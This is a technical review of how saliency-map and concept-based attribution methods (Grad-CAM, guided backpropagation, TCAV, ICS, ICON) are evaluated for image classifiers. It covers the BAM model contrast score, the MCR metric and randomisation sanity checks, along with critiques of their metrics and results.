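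A high correlation shows that a method separates the six networks that depend on the dog from the four that don't. A random ranking would put those six on top only once in 210 tries. But a high correlation can't show that a method tracks a gradual decline. It also can't rank two good methods, because the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.95 over ten independent points runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. The contrast at $k = 1.0$ is zero for every method because both terms come from the same network, so only nine points carry information about a method.

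Another difficulty is that the test images show dogs in bedrooms. In a network trained on images with dogs only in bamboo forests, a dog is evidence against "bedroom", so a method with signed scores, such as integrated gradients, should give the dog negative scores. Yang and Kim keep only the positive scores, so a correct map could be blank on the dog in the network where they expect the dog to stand out most.

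Grad-CAM also discards negative evidence, through its ReLU, but its contrasts closely followed the accuracy losses. The networks may have used the dog in a more complicated way than the design assumes, or Grad-CAM may have marked the dog for some reason other than its effect on the bedroom score. Maps of dogs in bamboo forests would help decide between these explanations.

### A replication with 53 kinds of object

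Li and colleagues repeated the comparison between object and scene models on eBAM, their larger dataset of 53 object and 100 scene classes. They trained a ResNet50 and a VGG16, an older convolutional architecture, and drew their test images from a validation set of 378,830. They tested only methods that work by backpropagation, because methods that alter the image many times would have taken too long. They did not include SmoothGrad, so the replication doesn't test its advantage over the plain gradient.

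One of the five methods, contrastive excitation backpropagation, was not in Yang and Kim's comparison. It starts at the output unit for a class and passes a probability down through the layers. Each neuron divides its probability among the neurons below that connect to it with positive weights, in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight. The method then does the same for an artificial "not this class" unit, whose incoming weights have the opposite signs, and subtracts the result, so neurons that contribute equally to both units cancel out.

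The table gives the average region attribution of the pasted objects in each model and the MCS that Li and colleagues report. The last column is the object model's average divided by the scene model's.

| Network and method | Object model | Scene model | MCS | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet50** | | | | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.754 | 0.261 | 0.492 | 2.9 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.293 | 0.025 | 0.268 | 11.7 |
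| Gradient | 0.090 | 0.019 | 0.071 | 4.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.046 | 2.6 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 1.9 |
| **VGG16** | | | | |
| Grad-CAM | 0.436 | 0.114 | 0.320 | 3.8 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.261 | 0.030 | 0.231 | 8.7 |
| Gradient | 0.105 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 5.8 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.051 | 6.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.079 | 0.031 | 0.048 | 2.5 |

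All five methods give the objects more attribution in the object model than in the scene model, on both architectures. On VGG16, guided backpropagation's value is almost seven times higher in the object model, so its scores on that network clearly depend on the task, although its maps may look unchanged.

Grad-CAM has the highest MCS by a wide margin, as it did among the pixel methods in Yang and Kim's experiment, but its lead depends on comparing the two models by subtracting rather than dividing. On ResNet50, Grad-CAM's region attribution is 0.754 in the object model and 0.261 in the scene model, a difference of about 0.49 and a ratio of 2.9. The plain gradient's attributions are 0.090 and 0.019, which give a difference of 0.071, about a seventh of Grad-CAM's, but a higher ratio of 4.7.

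Grad-CAM gives the objects 0.261 on the scene model, a ResNet50 that doesn't need them, while the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all give them less than 0.1 on the ResNet50 that does. This is the problem of scales that Yang and Kim warned about, and their rescaling did not remove it.

### Smooth maps and sparse maps

The difference in region attribution between two models depends partly on how evenly a method spreads its scores. Suppose two methods both put all their attribution on a 2,000-pixel dog in the object model and none on it in the scene model. In the object model, one method marks all 2,000 pixels equally, while the other marks 200 of them equally and leaves the rest at zero. Both maps have a maximum of 1 after rescaling, but the region attribution is 1.0 for the even map and 0.1 for the sparse one. The scores differ by a factor of ten, although both maps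 correctly show which model uses the dog.

Grad-CAM's stretched grids are smooth, whereas gradient maps consist largely of isolated specks. Much of Grad-CAM's lead in MCS may come from this.

It may also explain why SmoothGrad beat the plain gradient in Yang and Kim's results. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, which tends to even out the specks, and rescaling then stretches the flatter map back to the full range. If the sparse map in the example became completely flat over the dog, its region attribution would rise from 0.1 to 1.0, even though the same proportion of attribution would fall on the dog. A higher MCS therefore can't establish that SmoothGrad describes the network better than the plain gradient, although it may well do so.

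Some evidence for Grad-CAM's good result doesn't depend on scale. Grad-CAM also came close to the top in the series of ten networks, where the measure was a correlation, which stays the same when all of a method's contrasts shrink by the same factor.

Dividing instead of subtracting would introduce other distortions. Subtraction cancels a constant amount that a method adds to the region in both models, while division cancels a constant factor. Noise is closer to an added amount. If noise adds 0.05 to region attributions of 0.20 and 0.02, they become 0.25 and 0.07. The difference is still 0.18, but the quotient drops from 10 to 3.6. Quotients are also unstable when the scene model's value is near zero. Guided backpropagation's quotient of 6.7 on VGG16 has a denominator of only 0.009, so with rounding alone, the actual quotient could be anywhere from 6.3 to 7.1.

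A simple alternative would be to count the images in which an object has more attribution in the object model than in the scene model. This count would not depend on the size of the contrasts, but a method would get a perfect score even if the object had only slightly more attribution in the object model on every image.

### The model contrast ratio

Li and colleagues regard Grad-CAM's high MCS as unfair and propose the model contrast ratio (MCR). Despite its name, it is also a difference, but between shares of each map's total attribution. The printed formula contains the object model in both terms, so it would give every method a score of exactly zero. The subtracted term should presumably contain the scene model:

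$$\mathrm{MCR} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\left(\frac{\sum_p I_{c,p}\,\hat{e}_p(f_o, x)}{\sum_p \hat{e}_p(f_o, x)} - \frac{\sum_p I_{c,p}\,\hat{e}_p(f_s, x)}{\sum_p \hat{e}_p(f_s, x)}\right).$$

The numerators here also differ from the printed ones. Li and colleagues define the symbol in the numerator as the average over the region, but their results go up to 0.774, and the average over a region of 2,000 pixels can be at most 1/2,000 of the map's total. Their results make sense only if each numerator is the region's total, which makes each fraction the share of the map's attribution that falls on the object.

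Using shares removes the advantage of smooth maps in the example with the 2,000-pixel dog. Both methods now score 1, because all their attribution falls on the dog in the object model and none does in the scene model. Shares also bring the chance level to zero, because a random region that covers a tenth of the image gets about a tenth of the attribution in either model, and the two terms cancel.

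The new score changes the order considerably:

| Method | MCR, ResNet50 | MCR, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.653 | 0.774 |
| Gradient | 0.310 | 0.666 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.301 | 0.630 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.285 | 0.633 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.205 | 0.693 |

Contrastive excitation backpropagation comes first on both networks. Grad-CAM falls from first place to last on ResNet50, but only to second on VGG16. Li and colleagues attribute this difference to resolution. The layer Grad-CAM uses has a 7 by 7 grid in ResNet50 and a 14 by 14 grid in VGG16. An object a third to a half as wide as the image spans about two to three and a half cells on ResNet50 and twice as many on VGG16, so on ResNet50 much of the bright patch spills over the object's edges.

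MCR therefore has its own bias against coarse maps. Suppose a method reacts perfectly to the change of model, but its patch in the object model is two and a half times as large as the dog. Only 40 per cent of the attribution then falls on the dog, so the method can't score above 0.4. How much this matters depends on the use, because a coarse patch can show whether a network relies on the dog or the bedroom, but not whether it relies on the dog's ears or its collar.

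The choice of network affects the scores more than the choice among most of the methods. Apart from contrastive excitation backpropagation, the methods score between 0.205 and 0.310 on ResNet50 and between 0.630 and 0.693 on VGG16. Resolution can't fully explain the gap, because the plain gradient has one score per pixel in both networks and its MCR is still more than twice as high on VGG16.

Scores may be lower on ResNet50 because its gradients are noisier, or because the two ResNet50 models separate objects from scenery less cleanly than the two VGG16 models do. In the second case, the lower scores would partly reflect how the networks work rather than errors in the attribution maps. Neither MCS nor MCR can separate these cases, because the training labels determine only which model should rely on the object more, not by how much. Li and colleagues also found that rankings changed with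 the hyperparameters even when the architecture and metric were the same, so the gradient's lead of 0.009 over guided backpropagation on ResNet50 is very weak evidence that it is the better method.

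## Applying the model comparison to concept scores

TCAV gives no saliency map to average over a region, so Yang and Kim replace region attribution with the TCAV score, the share of images in which a step towards the concept raises the class score. To find the direction for "dog", they train a linear classifier to separate 100 composites with a dog from 100 scenes with no pasted object. They repeat this at several layers of the ResNet50, drop those whose score fails a two-sided t-test at the 0.01 level, and average the rest. They then subtract the scene model's average from the object model's. TCAV ranks first in both of their comparisons, based on scores computed this way.

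Unlike the other images, every dog composite has cut edges and a missing piece of scenery as well as a dog, so the learnt direction may partly represent "something pasted". Concept directions are sensitive to the choice of images. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, learnt directions for 32 concepts in one scene classifier from two different photo collections. Each direction recognised its concept well within its own collection, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only 0.078, where 0 is a right angle. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives examples of images that concept classifiers wrongly accept, and suggests that the "building" classifier responds to sky and the "dog" classifier to features of living animals.

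An irrelevant concept, such as the dog in the scene model, should score about 0.5, but a layer with a score near 0.5 tends to fail the t-test. The scene model's average therefore comes from the layers where the dog appears to matter.

### A colour that the network ignores

Schrouff and colleagues tested TCAV on BARS, a much simpler dataset of noisy black images with red or green bars that are either horizontal or vertical. A small three-layer network learns to classify the bars by orientation and gets every test image right. Colour is independent of orientation, so it does not help with this task. To confirm that the network does not use colour, the researchers changed the colour of the bars and compared the outputs, which differed by 0.0011 on average. This is firmer evidence than the accuracy figures for BAM, because it measures the output itself and the altered images look just like the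 training images.

TCAV nevertheless gave colour a significant score in two of the three layers.

The network encodes colour, in the sense that a linear classifier can tell red from green perfectly from the activations of any layer. But it uses colour only if changing the colour changes the output. The network was trained to identify orientation, and training doesn't penalise it for also encoding colour. Networks don't always keep information they don't use, though. In a second network, trained to name the colour, classifiers for orientation did little better than chance. The second network may add up the red and green over the whole image, which is enough to identify the colour but would discard the bar's orientation.

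TCAV was meant to solve this problem. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) explain in *α-TCAV* that the accuracy of the linear classifier shows whether a network encodes a concept, while the derivative of the class score along the concept's direction shows whether the network uses it. In BARS, the derivatives for colour were smaller than those for orientation. But TCAV then keeps only the signs of the derivatives, which causes the mistake.

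### What counting signs does to a small derivative

Take the last hidden layer of a network with two classes. If $a$ is the vector of activations, the output is $\sigma(w \cdot a + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and the derivative along the concept's direction $v$ is

$$S(x) = \sigma'(w \cdot a + b)\,(w \cdot v).$$

The first factor is always positive, so the derivative has the same sign as $w \cdot v$ for every image. Unless $w \cdot v$ is exactly zero, the TCAV score at this layer is 0 or 1, however small the derivative is. An irrelevant concept therefore can't get the 0.5 it is supposed to get. In earlier layers, the remaining ReLUs let the sign vary from image to image, so intermediate scores are possible.

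More data does not solve this. Schnoor and colleagues model the estimated derivative for one image as normally distributed around its true value $\mu$, with a standard deviation of $s/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ example images. The estimate is then positive with probability

$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a neutral concept, $\mu = 0$ and the sign is a coin flip at any $N$. For a negligible influence of $\mu = 0.02s$, the probability of a positive sign is 58 per cent with 100 examples and 98 per cent with 10,000, so a larger sample makes an unimportant concept look more important.

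In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) observed the instability in real networks. The variance of the concept's direction fell roughly as $1/N$, but in many settings the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off. They recommend averaging over several runs with fewer random images each. Averaging brings the score of a truly neutral concept close to 0.5, but it can't correct the score of a concept with a tiny, consistent influence.

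Schnoor and colleagues instead propose using all the images for one direction and replacing the sign with a smooth curve, $\Phi(\alpha S)$. With $\alpha = \sqrt{N}/s$, the result is the probability that the concept's true influence is positive. This improves the scores of borderline concepts, which no longer jump between 0 and 1. But the score still measures confidence in the sign of an influence, not its size, so with enough examples the negligible influence above would again score close to 1.

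### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues keep the size. Their Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS) applies integrated gradients inside the network. With $a$ for the activations of the image, $a'$ for those of a reference input, and $h_c$ for the part of the network that turns activations into the output for class $c$,

$$\mathrm{ICS}(x) = \big((a - a') \cdot v\big)\int_0^1 \nabla h_c\big(a' + t(a - a')\big) \cdot v \; dt.$$

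The first factor measures how far the image lies from the reference along the concept's direction. The integral is the average slope of the output in that direction along the path between the reference and the image. A concept's score for a whole class is the average ICS over images, rather than a count of positive values.

For the last layer of a two-class network, with a reference at which the network is undecided, the formula reduces to

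$$\mathrm{ICS}(x) = \cos^2\theta\,\big(\sigma(w \cdot a + b) - 0.5\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and $w$. An unused concept with a cosine of 0.05 gets at most 0.00125, although its TCAV score could be 1. The squared cosine also has a cost. If a poor sample of images yields a direction with a cosine of only 0.3 for a concept that the network does use, ICS is at most 0.045. In BARS, lowering the number of example images per dimension of the layer from 30 to 0.1 cut the contrast between the models from 0.45 to 0.15.

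### Medians at the extremes

To compare the two scores, Schrouff and colleagues use a stricter version of MCS:

$$\mathrm{MCS}_C = \mathrm{TCAV}_{C}(f_1) - \max_k \mathrm{TCAV}_{k}(f_2).$$

Here $f_1$ is the model that has concept $C$ as a target, and $f_2$ is the model to which $C$ is irrelevant. The second term is the concept's highest score for any class of $f_2$. The contrast is calculated separately for each layer and for many resamples of the example images. The table gives the medians for BARS, with 95 per cent intervals. The sign-based score should be 0.5. For ICS, measured here from a black reference image, higher is better.

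| Concept | Layer | MCS, sign-based TCAV | MCS, ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 1 | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Orientation | 2 | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.39) |
| Orientation | 3 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.48) |
| Colour | 1 | 0.93 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.47) |
| Colour | 2 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.50) |
| Colour | 3 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) |

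None of the sign-based medians is close to 0.5. A contrast of 0 means that the concept scored as high in the model that does not use it as in the model that depends on it. A contrast of 1 is also an error, because it means that the irrelevant concept scored 0, the value for a consistently negative influence. It would still count as a success under Yang and Kim's rule that a higher MCS is better.

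The colour rows are more serious because colour would pass any preliminary check on the linear classifier in the orientation network. Such a check would have excluded orientation in the colour network, which hardly encodes it.

The results for BAM show how the problem changes with depth. These are the ResNet50 medians for one object and one scene, where ICS uses a reference made by moving the activations a long way against the concept's direction:

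| Concept | Layer | MCS, sign-based TCAV | MCS, ICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Stage 3 | 0.04 (−0.36 to 0.51) | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.23) |
| Dog | Stage 4 | 0.37 (−0.02 to 0.91) | 0.07 (−0.07 to 0.21) |
| Dog | Stage 5 | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.48 (0.36 to 0.65) |
| Dog | Class scores | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 (0.70 to 0.79) |
| Bedroom | Stage 3 | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.69) | 0.10 (−0.08 to 0.29) |
| Bedroom | Stage 4 | 0.42 (0.17 to 0.75) | 0.44 (0.17 to 0.68) |
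| Bedroom | Stage 5 | 0.85 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.72 (0.57 to 0.84) |
| Bedroom | Class scores | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.90 (0.87 to 0.92) |

For the bedroom, the sign-based contrast is close to its ideal in stages 3 and 4 but departs from it near the output. This fits the explanation above, since later layers have less of the network after them to make the signs vary. ICS does best in those late layers. On EfficientNet-B3, a newer architecture, ICS also gave positive contrasts at the last layer, while the sign-based scores again missed 0.5.

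If each of the ten class scores flipped independently between 0 and 1 with equal probability, the maximum would be 1, and the contrast 0, in all but one case in 1,024. The dog's median of 1.00 shows that its scores are not independent, because in at least half of the resamples the dog's direction lowered the scores of all ten scenes together. A dog may really lower all ten scores, since it hides some of the scenery, but the sign of the effect doesn't show whether it is large enough to matter.

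The ICS values are not absolute measures of importance either. At the layer of class scores, the dog's contrast is 0.75 with the reference used in the table, 0.17 with a black image and 0.05 with a reference that leaves the network undecided. All three intervals exclude zero, so ICS separates the two models with every reference, but the size of the contrast depends mostly on which reference is used.

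### How the best method can still give false positives

Yang and Kim's ranking is compatible with the BARS result because Yang and Kim average over layers. For example, the dog might score 1 in every layer of the object model, and 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5 in four layers of the scene model. The t-test removes the two scores of 0.5, which were correct. The remaining 1 and 0 are both wrong, but they average to 0.5, so MCS equals its ideal value. Averaging also turns zeros and ones into intermediate values, which can look like graded importance in a series such as the ten scene models.

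A high MCS is therefore good evidence that the average TCAV score responds to the difference between two models, but poor evidence about a score from one layer of one model, which is often what a user has.

### Shortcuts in skin-cancer classifiers

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) compared models in a more realistic setting. They inserted a microscope lens into photographs of skin lesions and trained ten VGG16 networks, with the lens in 0 to 90 per cent of the melanoma images. The networks came to rely on the lens. When it was in 10 per cent of the melanoma training images, accuracy was 0.2 percentage points higher on test images with the lens inserted at the same rate than on clean ones. At 90 per cent, the difference was 7.0 points.

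On identical test images, TCAV scores differed only slightly and inconsistently between the network trained without the lens and the one that had seen it in 40 per cent of melanomas. TCAV also gave the lens a high score in the network that had never seen one. This is partly because Rane and colleagues convert each TCAV score to its distance from 0.5, so 0 and 1 both count as full importance, and a concept whose score flips between them always looks important. They also assume that the lens does not matter to a network that never trained on it, but an unfamiliar object can still affect a network's output. The lack of a clear difference between the two networks is therefore stronger evidence against TCAV than the high score.

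Their own method, ICON, estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the class labels. Where two concepts explain the same variation, ICON credits it to the stronger one. Across the ten networks, the lens's share at the output rose from about 0 to 43 per cent of what the listed concepts and classes explained. In the network trained without the lens, its share stayed below 1 per cent in the last two layers, even when nearly every melanoma in the test images had one. Crediting shared variation to the stronger concept helps to prevent false positives, but it could also hide a concept that the network uses if a stronger one usually accompanies it.

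In a hidden layer, a concept's share of the variation still measures encoding, which can differ greatly from use. Rane and colleagues show this with 90 small networks trained on synthetic images, where they could work out each concept's true share. Thirteen of the concepts were visible in the images but irrelevant to the label. Depending on how the labels were generated, these concepts accounted for 72 to 84 per cent of the total true importance two layers before the output, 32 to 46 per cent one layer before it, and 1 or 2 per cent at the output itself. A high ICON score in a hidden layer can therefore describe that layer correctly but give almost no information about the prediction.

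## Comparing a trained model with a randomised one

The comparisons so far need two trained networks and a dataset in which a concept matters more to one of them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks that need no special images. Each compares a trained network's saliency map with the map from another network of the same design. In the first check, the other network has random weights, and in the second, it was trained on shuffled labels. If the two maps are nearly the same, the attribution method can't help with tasks that depend on knowing what the network learnt, such as debugging it.

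### Random weights

In the first check, Adebayo and colleagues replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input. After each step they recompute the map for the same image and compare it with the original. In a variant, they randomise a single layer and leave the others as they were.

They randomised Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in 17 stages. They also used a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, both trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothes).

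They measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. Two are Spearman correlations between the maps' pixel rankings, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges.

The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, even when every weight was random. For another network, which estimated children's ages from bone X-rays, guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps with trained and fully random weights. The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM did change, so Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these two methods pass the test. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, because on Inception v3 its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as guided backpropagation's did.

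For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the sign of the attributions. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the correlation of absolute values stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that someone who looked only at brightness would miss.

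### Shuffled labels

In the second check, a network trains on the same images with the labels shuffled. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks this way on MNIST and Fashion MNIST until they gave the assigned label for more than 95 per cent of the training images. A network can reach that accuracy only by memorising the training images, and it does no better than guessing on new ones.

The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of a network that had learnt the true labels, and Grad-CAM's were more disconnected. Guided backpropagation's maps also changed visibly this time, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign and still showed the digit clearly. An analyst could easily mistake such maps for explanations of a working classifier.

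### An edge detector as a control

An edge detector marks sharp transitions in a picture without a trained model. Adebayo and colleagues found its output strikingly similar to the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which barely changed when the model's weights were randomised. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) point out in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that people notice edges anyway, so such maps tend to look right whatever the network does.

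Convolution itself can produce edges in a map. Adebayo and colleagues consider a network that slides one 3 by 3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU and adds up the results. Away from the border, its gradient at pixel $(i, j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km},$$

where $a$ is 1 for a neuron that is active and 0 for one that is not. In a uniform area the neighbouring neurons are all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge some are active and others are not, so the gradient changes and the edge appears on the map. The filter's weights can be random.

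Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes maps from different networks more similar. The background of an MNIST picture has the value 0, so the product is 0 there for every network, and any two maps of the same picture agree on most of it.

### No right answer for the random network

The tester knows that the dog should score lower in the scene model than in the object model, but nobody has comparable knowledge about a random network. Randomising the weights makes the relevant features irrelevant, as Yang and Kim write, only in the sense that they no longer lead to the right answer. The network still computes its output from the pixels, and removing the dog would usually change that output. A correct map of a random network therefore need not be blank and may well show edges.

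The tester can therefore judge only whether two maps are the same. A method that returned new random noise every time would pass easily, although its model contrast score would be about zero. A correct method could fail if both networks happen to depend on the same pixels.

### The objection from the choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed for this last reason. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a map of the trained network should highlight the digit. If the random network also forms a reasonable representation of the picture, its map should highlight the digit too. Both maps are then correct, and their similarity is no evidence against the method. ImageNet photographs may have a milder form of the problem, since many show one centred object.

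They express the argument as a causal graph with four variables: the task $T$, the image $X$, the choice $M$ between a trained and a random model, and the saliency map $S$. Arrows run from $X$ and $M$ to $S$, because the map depends on both. Arrows also run from $T$ to $M$, because the trained model learnt that task, and from $T$ to $X$, because the test images come from it. This creates a back-door path, $M \leftarrow T \rightarrow X \rightarrow S$, through which the model and the map can be associated even if the model does not affect the map.

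The standard remedy is to compare the maps separately for each task and then average. With $M_t$ for the model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ for the random model, the corrected comparison is

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

The original check is the special case with only the natural task.

The causal graph is less convincing than the objection it is meant to support, because Adebayo and colleagues compare maps of the same image, and holding $X$ fixed blocks the path through $X$. But a trained model's map still depends on which task the model learnt, so a small change on one task doesn't show that the change is small on others. This is enough to refute the general claim that guided backpropagation doesn't depend on the model's weights. The average difference across tasks is a poor summary, because positive and negative differences can cancel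 and the result depends on which tasks the tester includes.

### Tasks on which guided backpropagation passes

Yona and Greenfeld's first task was to detect whether half of an MNIST digit was missing. They deleted half of the digit in about every second picture and trained a network to perfect accuracy. For an intact digit, guided backpropagation's map of this network differed clearly from its map of a random network. For a network trained to identify digits, the same difference is close to zero. If both tasks are equally likely beforehand, an intact digit has a probability of 2/3 of coming from the digit identification task and 1/3 of coming from the missing-half task. Weighting the two differences by these probabilities gives a corrected difference of about a third of the one for the missing-half task, which is clearly not zero.

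The next experiment used two tasks on the same images, as BAM does. Each image contained a digit, and some also had a rectangle or empty circle added. One network learnt to name the digit and the other to identify any added shape, both with 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second. These maps also differed from the random network's maps.

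For the last experiment, Yona and Greenfeld combined pairs of small ImageNet photographs into single pictures, placing the two photographs in random positions. One photograph came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group. They fine-tuned a ResNet18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 0.77, compared with 0.20 for guessing. In a picture of an espresso and a baboon, both methods gave positive scores only to the espresso when applied to the fine-tuned network, but to both photographs when applied to a random ResNet18 or to the ImageNet network before fine-tuning.

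Guided backpropagation passed all three tests, so it does depend on the weights. However, the evidence is example maps judged by eye, and Yona and Greenfeld give no numerical measure of how often or how strongly the maps changed.

### Why BAM gives a worse result

BAM also trains two networks for different tasks on the same images, yet guided backpropagation did badly there. The results differ partly because the tests set different standards. Yona and Greenfeld ask whether the maps differ, while Yang and Kim measure how much they differ over 10,000 images. In the replication with 53 kinds of object, guided backpropagation attributed more to the objects in the object model on both architectures, so it would have passed a yes-or-no version of BAM too. The model contrast score also penalises sparse maps, which partly explains guided backpropagation's low score.

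The images also differ. In those with a black background, only the digit and the added shape have edges. In the ImageNet pairs, the relevant and irrelevant objects are in separate photographs. A BAM dog has a sharply cut outline and sits in a scene full of other edges, so a method that favours edges will mark the dog whether or not the network depends on it.

The difficulty of the task explains less. The digit tasks were easy, but accuracy on the ImageNet pairs was well below the 91 per cent of BAM's object model and the 94 per cent of its scene model. Shared starting weights can't be the whole explanation either, since guided backpropagation did distinguish the fine-tuned ResNet18 from the same network before fine-tuning. Region scores for the ImageNet pairs would show whether guided backpropagation does better there or whether visual inspection is a more lenient test.

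### Noise and half-random networks

The objection from the choice of task leaves a puzzle. If the digit matters to both networks, why did the plain gradient's maps change so much? Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, suggest that noise is part of the answer. For two patches $A$ and $B$, SSIM is the product of two factors. The first compares the patches' mean scores, and the second is

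$$\frac{c + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B)}{c + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)},$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Independent noise has a covariance of about zero, which makes the second factor tiny. Pure noise therefore gets a nearly perfect result, and noisy gradient maps have an advantage over smooth ones. Adebayo and colleagues had themselves compared gradient maps with random noise, to calibrate their measures, and all four averages were within 0.002 of zero. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, a 2021 replication, adds that random weights may make the network's function less smooth, and so its gradients noisier.

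Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no set of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so the lake should be dark in a correct map both before and after randomisation. Large activations also tend to stay influential. If one group of neurons has activations ten times as large as another group of the same size, then with random weights the weaker group makes the larger contribution to a neuron above at most about 6 per cent of the time. In a ResNet, skip connections also carry signals around the randomised layer unchanged.

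*FedXCrop* (2026) illustrates the problem with a test on a crop disease classifier. The table gives the average Spearman correlation with the original map over 40 images as the model is randomised from the top layer down.

| Layers randomised so far | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And blocks 14 to 17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
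| And blocks 10 to 13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| And blocks 6 to 9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails, because low-level image structure determines much of its map. But in the first two rows the lower layers keep their trained weights, so the similarity may reflect what those layers learnt. When the whole network is random, only the image and the architecture can produce similarity, and the two methods give much closer results.

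Binder and colleagues also tested the methods by blurring the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This result counts against rejecting guided backpropagation on the randomisation check alone, but it doesn't establish that it is the better method, because removal tests also have faults, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. They recommend using the randomisation check only to decide whether a map changes at all, not to rank methods that pass.

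A map may also describe a partly randomised network correctly and still be useless for debugging. In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) found that randomising a single layer at the top or bottom of the network reduced ImageNet accuracy to chance. If the map looks the same afterwards, the user can't tell from it that the classifier no longer works.

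### Revised checks

One of the three changes Hedström and colleagues tried was to randomise from the bottom up, which made every method's maps change more, including guided backpropagation's. Another was to average each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, to remove noise before the comparison. This made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet18, so the noise that averaging removes seems to explain only about a tenth of the gap.

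The third change replaces similarity with complexity. Hedström and colleagues sort a map's scores into 100 bins, compute the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and measure its relative rise when all weights become random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ is the map of the random network. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. This version gives the change an expected direction, since a random network should produce a less orderly map. But a histogram ignores position. If a bright patch moved from the dog to the bed without changing its shape, the score would be zero, although the map had changed completely. Random attributions, which should come last, also ranked above Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad in some settings. All ten methods changed to some degree, so all of them pass the yes-or-no test.

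The choice of similarity measure remains a problem. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values, so it can hide a large change. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests an image classifier that produces its own map. The maps from before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but the overlap between their brightest tenths was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which examines weather models, adds a control by also correlating each map with the input, which helps to show whether two maps are alike only because both copy the input.

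*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the paths by which a method distributes attribution through the network, instead of the finished maps. These paths differ between trained and random networks even where the maps look alike, which shows that the method's calculation depends on the weights. However, this does not help a user who sees only the map.

Reviews still repeat the finding that guided backpropagation fails these checks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), for example, repeats it and describes the checks as necessary but not sufficient. The later experiments support the narrower conclusion that the method does respond to the weights, but on ordinary photographs often too little for a person to notice.

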